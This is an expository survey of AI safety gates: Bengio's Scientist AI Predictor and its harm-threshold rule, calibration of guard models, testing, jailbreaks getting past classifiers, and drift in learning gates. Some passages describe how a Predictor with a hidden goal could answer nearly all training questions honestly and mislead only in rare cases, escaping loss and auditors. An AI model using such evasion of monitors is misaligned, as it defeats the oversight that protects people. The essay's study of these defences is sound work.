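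One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that the paper draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. A model that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player when somebody plays the move it rates highest. Another commenter argues more modestly that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it depends more on outcomes, measures them over a longer period, and involves tighter feedback between the system and the world. A system trained for years on a company's share price would be at one extreme, and one trained only on the quality of its answers would be at the other. This view is easier to defend and is enough reason to prefer a predictor as a gate, but it doesn't guarantee that the gate will be safe.

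### The log-odds rule

In the third stage, the scaffold deploys the Predictor behind a gate. People first describe in ordinary language the harm they want to prevent, such as "serious data loss at the company". The Predictor then estimates the probability of that harm if the scaffold releases the answer (p₁) and if it withholds it (p₀). The gate compares the two:

excess = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

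Each term is the log-odds of harm, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A negative excess counts as zero. If the excess reaches a threshold α, the gate withholds the answer. The same rule can apply to an agent's actions if there is a safe alternative.

For the database script, suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the agent does nothing and 1% if it runs the script. The excess is −4.60 − (−6.91) = 2.31, so with α = 1 the gate blocks the script. An excess of 1 means the odds of harm are about 2.7 times as high.

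| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Excess | Decision with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 20% | 35% | 0.77 | Release |
| 20% | 50% | 1.39 | Withhold |

The rule allows larger increases in risk when harm is already likely. It blocks the script for adding less than one percentage point of risk, but allows an answer that raises the risk from 20% to 35%. A designer who finds that unacceptable could also limit the increase in percentage points.

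The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. For a person in crisis, getting no answer may be more dangerous, and stopping an agent halfway through repairing a power network could be worse than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis and that an agent needs a conservative default to fall back on.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, each with an excess of 0.5, and the gate allows them all. If the effects are additive, the total excess is 5, and a risk that began at 0.1% ends at about 13%. Giving the gate the full history doesn't solve this by itself, because earlier actions raise both p₁ and p₀, and the rule counts only the difference. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the excess over the whole deployment. It suggests dividing that limit into a budget for individual releases, but leaves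 the details to future work.

A single probability also doesn't show how uncertain the Predictor's estimate is. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes using a range of probabilities and applying the threshold to the highest. If the script's chance of causing harm were between 0.2% and 1%, the gate would withhold it because 1% is above the threshold, even though 0.2% is below it. Under this proposal, the gate could also defer the decision instead of releasing or withholding the script.

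### The safety bound

All of this depends on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a Predictor that gets them dangerously wrong. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the gate would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

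R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, among randomly initialised Predictors with about that loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The short proof sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. By assumption, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. Like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about the Command Gate, this theorem follows almost directly from its conditions. Its value depends on whether R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly.

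### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

The paper's case for a small R concerns harms that a single mistake couldn't cause. In its example, a Predictor acts as the gate for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Causing that harm might take 100 crucial turns of conversation with each user, so the gate would have to make 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

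The paper offers this only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independent errors. But independence matters a great deal here, because neural networks tend to make related mistakes. Suppose a Predictor underestimates the harm of encouraging lonely people to rely on a chatbot instead of their friends. It might then approve most of the 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one Predictor in a hundred made this one error, the dangerous share would be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such a Predictor meets the definition of "dangerous" even though it has no hidden goal.

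Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to include a meaningful share of questions about harm. A broad blind spot should then increase the loss, and training should tend to correct it. This works best for errors that affect many training questions. They concede in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the errors that enable harm barely change the loss.

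Measuring R is also difficult. A randomly initialised network is almost never as accurate as a trained one, so nobody could collect enough random networks at the levels of loss that matter. The paper instead proposes training many Predictors and having testers search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since the testers might have missed some.

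### Whether training favours them

The argument for a small C depends on consequence invariance. If training doesn't reward a Predictor for causing harm, or for causing anything else, it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could still favour them by accident, if they share some feature that it rewards.

One such feature might be planning, which is useful for many problems and so may help a network predict well. The network may then use that skill for a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to give many false estimates of harm that are consistent with each other, which would raise its loss. Its explanations would also have to support these estimates, which gives auditors evidence to look for.

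However, because the loss is an average, a network would incur only a very small penalty if it answered nearly all training questions honestly and gave false answers only in rare situations that mattered to its goal. The explanations help only with what the network can express in words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might hold beliefs it can't express this way, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge. They suggest testing whether information available during training, such as the gradients used to update the network, can predict which Predictors are dangerous. If it can, C may be large.

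Readers who reject the assumption about C can fall back on a simpler result in the paper's appendix. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches Pₙ, and its behaviour behind the gate approaches that of Pₙ. The result does not specify how much computing power is enough. It assumes that Pₙ itself would be safe behind the gate over a whole deployment. The main argument needs the same assumption, and someone must check it for each use.

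LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press statement for the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for hidden goals, since a more accurate Predictor has less room for a consistent set of lies. But it doesn't follow for the gate as a whole, because a lower α still blocks more legitimate work, and a more accurate Predictor is also more useful to someone planning an attack.

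### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem measures harm by Pₙ, the best estimate the data allow, not by what would really happen. If the data contain nothing about a new hazard, a Predictor can meet the paper's definition of safety and still approve something deadly. A sound estimate should be uncertain about unfamiliar things, which would make the gate more cautious, but the theorem doesn't establish that Pₙ accounts for the dangers that matter.

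*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that an earlier theorem by Bengio's group assumes the correct theory of the world is among those the system considers. The 2026 paper keeps this assumption in its argument for accuracy and defends it by allowing theories of any length in words, mathematics or computer code. This makes it likely that a correct theory is included, but a Predictor with limited data and computing power may still give that theory little weight.

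The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts and not about what an agent would do, since "what would an expert chemist do next?" is a way of getting instructions. A second copy of the system would screen the questions. The gate would need an exemption from the ban on asking about agents, because it can hardly estimate the harm from an answer without predicting what people will do with it. Whoever controls the unrestricted version could therefore still misuse it. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio considers a technical solution insufficient for this reason, and that LawZero has set up a board to help with difficult decisions.

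*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* similarly argues that no theorem about training can stop somebody from building an agent around the Predictor. LawZero now intends to build one itself. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio explained that one can choose actions using the Predictor's estimates of how likely each is to achieve a user's goal while remaining safe. He believes that similar mathematics can make such an agent safe, but the 2026 paper does not cover agents.

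Under this plan the same model would serve as both agent and gate. Bengio sees this as an advantage, because an agent trained jointly with its gate would have no incentive to outwit the gate. But the two would also share blind spots. If the model wrongly classifies a script as harmless, it may propose the script as an agent and then approve it as a gate. By contrast, Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier benefits because the two parts tend to make different mistakes.

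*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer in a larger system. If an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the patch's likely benefits and harms, and independent verification and operational controls would provide more protection. This seems sensible because the Predictor's guarantee doesn't cover unintentional errors.

### What LawZero has built, and whether it will be in time

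The 2026 paper contains no experiments. According to Wiblin, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is faster and could soon show whether a model becomes more honest without losing ability, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer hold, because they apply to a Predictor that starts from random weights.

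Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (July 2026) describes LawZero as an organisation of about 40 people that had not yet settled on a product. Its immediate aim, Patriquin reports, was a gate that could be attached to other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

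Bengio argues that the method need not cost more than ordinary training. In the 80,000 Hours transcript of the same interview, he says it requires changing only the training objective and the data. Developers could keep their existing kinds of neural network and most of their training text. He also expects the model to reason better in unfamiliar situations, because it learns causes and not just patterns in text. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in it, Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they had.

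Training a frontier-scale Predictor would be very expensive even if it cost no more than ordinary training. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio saying that the gate must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He estimates that a Predictor at that scale would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) breaks down as C$150 million and €100 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for researchers and computing infrastructure. The funding is enough for serious experiments but well short of Bengio's estimate.

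Running the gate could also take a lot of compute. Each decision takes at least two estimates of harm, one for releasing and one for withholding. If the Explainer tried 20 sets of statements for each estimate, a single decision would need 40 evaluations by a very large model. An operator would probably have to screen the traffic first with a probe that uses little compute.

Some critics doubt that the approach would work even with enough money. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the approach would run into the same alignment failures as agents and falls short in both theory and practice. Readers of Wiblin's interview mostly worried instead that a system that only answers questions will lose out to systems that act. One compared an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI does the shooting. Another expected many developers to ask a Scientist AI how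 to build superintelligence without asking whether they should.

These objections are weaker against a gate than against a replacement for agents, since a gate works alongside the agent and doesn't have to outperform it. Timing is a more serious problem, because agents keep improving while LawZero develops its method. Fine-tuning an open model is probably the quickest way to have a gate ready in 2027. If LawZero does that, it will have to show through testing that the gate is honest, because the safety bound won't apply.

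## Setting the threshold and testing the gate

A gate that makes very few mistakes can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the gate catches 90 of those. The two false positive rates below are close to what Anthropic has reported for its newer and older classifiers:

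| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.38% | About 38,000 | 90 | 0.24% |

The last column depends on how common the harm is as well as on the gate. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have mental-health conversations of the kinds it monitors. That is a share of users, not of exchanges, but if 0.1% of exchanges were of this kind, the better gate would catch 9,000 a day and wrongly flag 5,000, so about 64% of its flags would be right.

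### Matching the response to the odds

If 1.8% of flags are right, refusing every flagged request turns away about 56 harmless users for each harmful one. At 0.24%, it turns away more than 420. An operator might accept either figure for requests about nerve agents, but hardly for requests to write insults. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is easier to justify, because harmless users still get an answer. Closing an account over one flag would be indefensible at either rate.

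Human review is fairer but expensive. If a reviewer needs three minutes per flag, the better gate creates about 255 hours of work a day and needs 32 reviewers, while the worse gate needs about 238.

A second stage can greatly reduce the number of flags. Suppose a larger classifier reads only the 5,090 flagged exchanges, keeps 81 of the 90 harmful ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest. That leaves 331 flags, about a quarter of them right, and two people can review them all. However, the second stage misses nine more harmful exchanges, bringing the total to 19. To miss fewer, the designer can lower the first threshold and send more traffic to the second stage, as Anthropic does with its probe. The 5% rate has to be measured on flagged exchanges. A rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low, because the first stage has already picked out the confusing cases.

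### A threshold from costs

The designer can also work out where the threshold should be. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive, C_miss the cost of a missed harm, and p the probability that an exchange is harmful. Acting on the exchange costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average, and letting it through costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too.

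Suppose a bank's assistant sometimes gets questions from thieves who want to take over an account. Each thief it helps costs the bank £1,000 on average. Each genuine customer it refuses costs £10, because the customer phones a branch instead. The threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. If a question has a 3% chance of coming from a thief, answering costs £30 on average and refusing costs £9.70, so the bank should refuse even though the person asking is probably a genuine customer. Elkan makes the same point about a large card payment, which a bank may sensibly decline even if it is probably legitimate.

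Now suppose a member of staff who is always right can check a question for £1 before the assistant answers. Answering without a check is cheapest when p is below 0.1%, because at 0.1% the expected loss from answering is 0.001 × £1,000 = £1, the price of a check. Refusing without a check is cheapest when p is above 90%, because at 90% the expected loss from refusing is 0.1 × £10 = £1. The bank should send everything in between to staff. A gate with three responses therefore needs two thresholds, and it will rarely refuse automatically when review is cheap.

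Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If the bank records £1,000 lost for each thief it helps and also £1,000 saved for each thief it refuses, it counts the same money twice, and its threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. Costs can differ from case to case. Wrongly declining a payment annoys the customer about equally whatever its size, but approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, so the threshold should be lower for large payments. A gate can likewise have separate thresholds for weapons and for spam.

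Any threshold on a true probability implies how many times worse a missed harm is than a false positive. Shieldstral's default of 0.5, read as a probability, implies that the two are equally bad, while a threshold of one in a million implies that a missed harm is about a million times worse. Nobody can say with much confidence how bad it is to help a poisoner, but a reviewer can ask whether people believe the implied ratio.

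Other ways of choosing a threshold leave this ratio unstated. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. One picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the share of harmful examples caught minus the share of harmless ones flagged. In the illustration above, this index treats missing one harmful exchange as equally bad as flagging about 100,000 harmless ones, because each is 1% of its class. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the gate catches them all. A single harmless example mislabelled as harmful could then make the gate flag most of its traffic.

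### Why the scores have to be calibrated

The cost rule requires the probability of harm, but a gate's score may not be that probability. A gate is calibrated if its scores match how often harm occurs, so that one in ten of the exchanges it scores at 0.1 is harmful. Suppose the bank's gate gives a score of 0.002 to questions that come from thieves 3% of the time. Because the score is below the threshold of 0.01, the gate lets them through, although refusing them would cost a third as much. This can happen even if the gate ranks all questions correctly from least to most risky.

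Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

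If a guard gives 800 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives 200 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 = 8%. The best guard for prompts averaged 14.4%, and the best for answers 11.4%. Most guards were overconfident. On jailbreak prompts, the guard WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so its confidence was unreliable even though it classified well. Newer guards have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers it tested but made more of its mistakes at over 90% confidence.

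The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a single number, T, fitted on labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied it to six general-purpose models used as gates. The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with a T of 2.7 and 0.62 with a T of 9. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the gate gets no better at telling harmful from harmless.

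Temperature scaling adjusts all scores by one number, so it may still leave the extremes wrong, and these matter most when harm is rare and costly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that either act automatically or hand a case to a reviewer. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, temperature scaling made the cost rule perform worse for one model. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a difference between five errors and one among 1,000 cases, but it illustrates how little data there is at the extremes. Fitting the threshold to past cases instead runs into the same shortage of data. Doing so cost slightly less than the cost rule for one model when a wrong action cost ten reviews, but about 50% more for another when a wrong action cost 100.

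A change in how common harm is also spoils calibration. Test sets often contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, while real traffic contains very few. Elkan shows how to correct for this. In terms of odds,

odds in traffic = odds in the test set × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where b is the share of harmful examples in the test set and b′ their share in traffic. In a test set that is half harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means a probability of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. To apply a 1% threshold, the gate should act only on scores above 0.999. The correction assumes that the harmful texts in traffic resemble the harmful texts in the test, and likewise for the harmless ones, which a new style of attack would upset.

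According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a threshold can be calculated directly from the relative severity of false positives and false negatives only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. Realistic training data can also reduce false positives. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard for Taiwan, found fewer of them when 7.2% of the training examples were unsafe, as in its local data, than when safe and unsafe examples were balanced. However, the guard also caught slightly less harm.

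### Guards that leave no threshold to set

A guard that reasons before it answers often gives scores close to zero or one, whether or not its answer is right. Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. An operator could therefore do little to reduce that guard's false positives by moving the threshold.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning affects a guard model's ability to catch unsafe text when few false alarms are allowed. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to detect unsafe text. With reasoning and the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones with reasoning and 40% without. In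 one example, a model first gave a safe prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it reasoned. Reasoning did improve overall accuracy, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the guard that does worse at the threshold a busy service needs. Combining the scores from both modes preserved much of the advantage of each.

Well-ordered scores also help an operator decide what to send for a second opinion. When Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, sent on the lowest-confidence half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. In Hu's version of this test, the model that gained least still got about a quarter of its remaining verdicts wrong. People can't review half of 10 million exchanges, but a larger classifier might be able to.

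### Testing the gate

An operator needs several kinds of test:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples, by category and language | Topics and languages where the gate is weak | Error rates in real traffic |
| Harmless near-misses | Reliance on alarming words | How often such requests occur |
| Expert red-teaming | New ways past the gate | That no others exist |
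| Shadow deployment | The flag rate on real traffic | Missed harms, and how users react to a refusal |
| Random sample of passed traffic | Common kinds of missed harm | Rare kinds |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contains an example of a safety case, a structured argument from test results to a decision about release.

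The operator should count false positives and misses separately on **held-out examples**, which are ones that nobody used to train the gate or set its threshold. In Hu's tests on seven benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-5.4 mini were right on 83% and 86% of items, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless ones and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while GPT-5.4 mini flagged 10% and missed 19%. The better choice depends on the traffic. A model that missed 54% of harmful items came out best when at most 5% of content was harmful, because it raised so few false alarms, though weighting misses more heavily favoured other models.

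An average over categories can mislead just as badly. A version of ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items in Hu's tests, many of which fell outside the four kinds of harm it covers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a smaller version blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the same harmful questions. A hospital and a social network could reasonably choose differently between the two. Errors also need to be counted separately for each language. HaloGuard 2.0 missed nearly five times as many harmful answers in Hindi as in English.

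Some of a gate's apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark's labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examined 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with the labels. It concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless texts wrongly labelled harmful, such as obvious exaggeration, but that only 3% of the apparent false positives were mislabelled. The GLiGuard researchers mostly blamed the labels for false positives instead. Both teams were judging their own products. An operator can find out which errors are real under its own policy by having people who know the policy label a few hundred examples without seeing the gate's verdicts.

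### From benchmark scores to real traffic

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards, and one of the better-balanced ones wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe prompts. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would come to about 911,000 false positives daily. The real number would probably be much lower, because most people don't send the awkward prompts that fill a benchmark. OpenAI likewise warns that the error rates from its own tests for sensitive conversations don't represent average traffic, because it selects cases that are likely to make the model fail.

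Even a collection of ordinary conversations gives only a rough estimate of how often a classifier will refuse real traffic. Anthropic set its previous classifiers and its exchange classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic, respectively, a nearly twofold difference.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each category's failure rate by how often the category occurs in real use. A gate might miss 1% of harmful requests in each of two categories, one that makes up one exchange in 1,000 and another that makes up one in a million. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, it would then miss 100 requests a day in the first category and one every ten days in the second. The operator also has to weigh how much harm a miss in each category could do, since the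 rare category may be the one about weapons.

**Near-misses** are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark of such prompts, includes "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of XSTest's safe prompts. That rate may be tolerable for a general chatbot, where near-misses are a small part of the traffic, but they are most of a toxicology service's traffic. Such a service should write its own near-misses with the help of toxicologists.

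### What a clean result is worth

Red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so the number they find is a poor measure of how often ordinary users would meet one. Finding none is also hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials without harm it takes to rule out a given rate of harm. If 1% of trials would produce harm, the chance of seeing none in 299 independent trials is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

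Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe gate 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign is about as informative as 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harm, if the benchmark is meant to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A campaign that would break safe and unsafe gates equally often gives no information about which kind it is testing. An operator should therefore ask a red team what it has broken before and what it failed to break, as well as how many hours it spent.

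**Shadow deployment** measures how much real traffic the gate flags, which red-teaming can't do. The 0.05% in the illustration is the share flagged in Anthropic's month-long trial. People would have to read a sample of the flags to find out how many were wrong. Users see no refusals during the trial, so it also can't show whether they would rephrase, complain or leave.

To look for missed harm, people can read a **random sample of passed traffic**. In the illustration, the gate misses ten harmful exchanges among the almost 10 million it passes. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read about 2.6 million. If a sample of 3,000 contains no harm, then harm probably makes up less than 0.1% of passed traffic, but that could still mean nearly 10,000 missed harmful exchanges a day.

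Reading the exchanges that scored just below the threshold is more productive, as long as the gate's mistakes score close to it. A harmful request in a language the gate handles poorly may get a very low score. Some of the sample therefore has to be random, and some should come from the categories and languages on which the gate did badly in the earlier tests.

### The limits of filtering from outside

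Better testing can't supply information that the gate never receives. A locksmith and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, and the text doesn't show who is asking. OpenAI says that signs of self-harm or violence may also be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. It now gives ChatGPT short safety summaries as context in such cases, and describes the problem as long-term.

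Other requests do harm only in combination. A person could ask about a chemical's suppliers from one account, its storage from another and a building's ventilation from a third, and each answer might be harmless alone. A gate could catch this only by linking the accounts and storing their requests. That would mean monitoring many innocent people and giving the gate memory between decisions, which designers of non-agentic gates try to avoid.

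Gates also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some language models can receive harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, and it uses models that, as they acknowledge, behave in a contrived way. The result rules out a guarantee that works for every model, but it doesn't show how often a gate on an ordinary chatbot will fail. It also concerns filters without access to the model's internal activity, so it doesn't directly cover probes.

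Ball and colleagues also use this argument against Scientist AI. Bengio's group accepts that a gate must be as intelligent as the agent it guards. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a gate would still use the untrusted agent. One answer is that a Predictor that only estimates harm doesn't do the agent's work, but this answer becomes less convincing if LawZero builds an agent from the same Predictor.

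Most people who build gates claim only that a partial barrier makes an attack slower, less reliable and more expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, four jailbreaks got past the older classifiers on every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Many people who would spend an afternoon trying to misuse a model won't spend 100 hours, and those who do give the operator more chances to notice them. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can copy it in a minute, and it will keep working until the operator changes the gate.

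## Why a gate that keeps learning can drift

A learning gate could start blocking a newly published jailbreak within hours, without waiting for people to approve a release, but it may also drift. To change itself in use, the gate needs a signal about which of its past verdicts were wrong. Nobody can work out the correct verdict under the policy for millions of exchanges a day, so the operator relies on signals that match the policy only roughly, such as appeals, user reports or a larger model's verdicts. The gate also affects which signals arrive next, because people it blocks may appeal, while people it wrongly helps have no reason to complain. An error can therefore produce data that make it look correct, and the next update strengthens it.

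Only the first step applies to every learning gate. An operator can pay for better labels, and some gates hardly affect their own traffic, so the size of the risk depends on how the gate learns.

### Complaints from one side

Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 5,000 people in one week and lets 10 harmful exchanges through. If 10% of the blocked people appeal and somebody reports 1% of the harmful exchanges, the gate receives 500 signals to loosen and, on average, 0.1 to tighten. The signals to loosen outnumber the signals to tighten by 5,000 to 1, although wrongful blocks outnumbered missed harms by only 500 to 1.

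Giving more weight to each missed harm helps, but not enough. If one missed harm is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, the week's misses are twice as bad in total as its wrongful refusals. A learner that adjusted the gate to reduce the worse kind of error would tighten it. But a learner working from the signals would compare 500 appeals with 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and loosen it.

The operator could divide each count by its reporting rate, which recovers the true 5,000 and 10. But the 1% rate is very hard to estimate, since it depends on harms that nobody reported. Reports of harm would arrive only about once every ten weeks, and each would count as 100 harms. The gate would loosen for weeks and then tighten sharply after a single report.

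If an operator ignores appeals and instead learns from human review of flagged exchanges, the gate gets no labels for kinds of harm it never flags, because reviewers only confirm or overturn its flags. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes similar one-sided feedback in lending, card fraud and spam detection, and analyses why a learner does badly if it simply trains on the labels its own decisions produce.

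More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can be restated as a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the first group and lowers it by the same amount for the second, which makes up 90% of applicants. With complete data, the best setting is zero, which treats the groups alike. At any higher setting, the lender accepts only the first group. Everyone it accepts repays, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum and gives the second group the lowest possible score, even though the applicants' behaviour never changed. The model is deliberately crude, since it can't represent that both groups repay, but a real gate also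 has to generalise from the cases it sees to the ones it doesn't.

Valdrighi and colleagues address this by giving each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and training against the worst case in that range. The possible error in each update shrinks as the ranges narrow and the rejected group gets smaller. In their lending simulation, the results came close to those of training with every label. A gate has less information than a lender, because it rarely finds out what people did with the answers it let through, while a lender eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted.

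Commercial pressure probably pushes in the same direction as appeals. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the EU forum Futurium, argues that a monitor that learns on the job will learn to favour throughput over scrutiny, because the operator's tolerance for delay shapes its training signal. The piece offers no data, but operators would probably hear complaints about false positives first, since those annoy customers, while missed harms often hurt other people.

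### Retraining on traffic the gate has shaped

A gate can drift even if every label is correct. Suppose a service blocks any category in which more than 5% of requests are harmful. It gets 1,000 chemistry requests a day, 10 of them harmful, so the gate should allow them. Then suppose a bad update makes the gate block them all for a month. Nine in ten of the legitimate users give up, while the attackers keep trying. That leaves 99 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones a day, so about 9% are now harmful, and retraining on correctly labelled traffic keeps the block in place. The gate's data can therefore support either policy, depending on which one it has been following.

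Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. They write repeated retraining as

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

θₜ is the model's weights after t rounds, D(θₜ) is the distribution of the data while that model is in use, and ℓ is the loss. Each round finds the weights with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous weights produced. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

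Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data move when the weights change, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly a change in the data or the weights affects the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

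If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A gate could alternate in a similar way. Suppose it blocks a scam and the scammers move elsewhere. Messages of that kind then contain almost no fraud, so the retrained gate stops blocking them, and the scammers return.

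It's hard to tell whether a real gate meets the condition. The loss of a large guard model generally doesn't have the required shape, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The loss of a linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights could have that shape, but the operator would still have to estimate ε by changing the gate and measuring how the traffic changes.

People adapt to software that judges their words. A list of words with negative meanings in finance, published in 2011, became a common tool for training programs that read company reports. Companies that expected many machine readers then used those words less.

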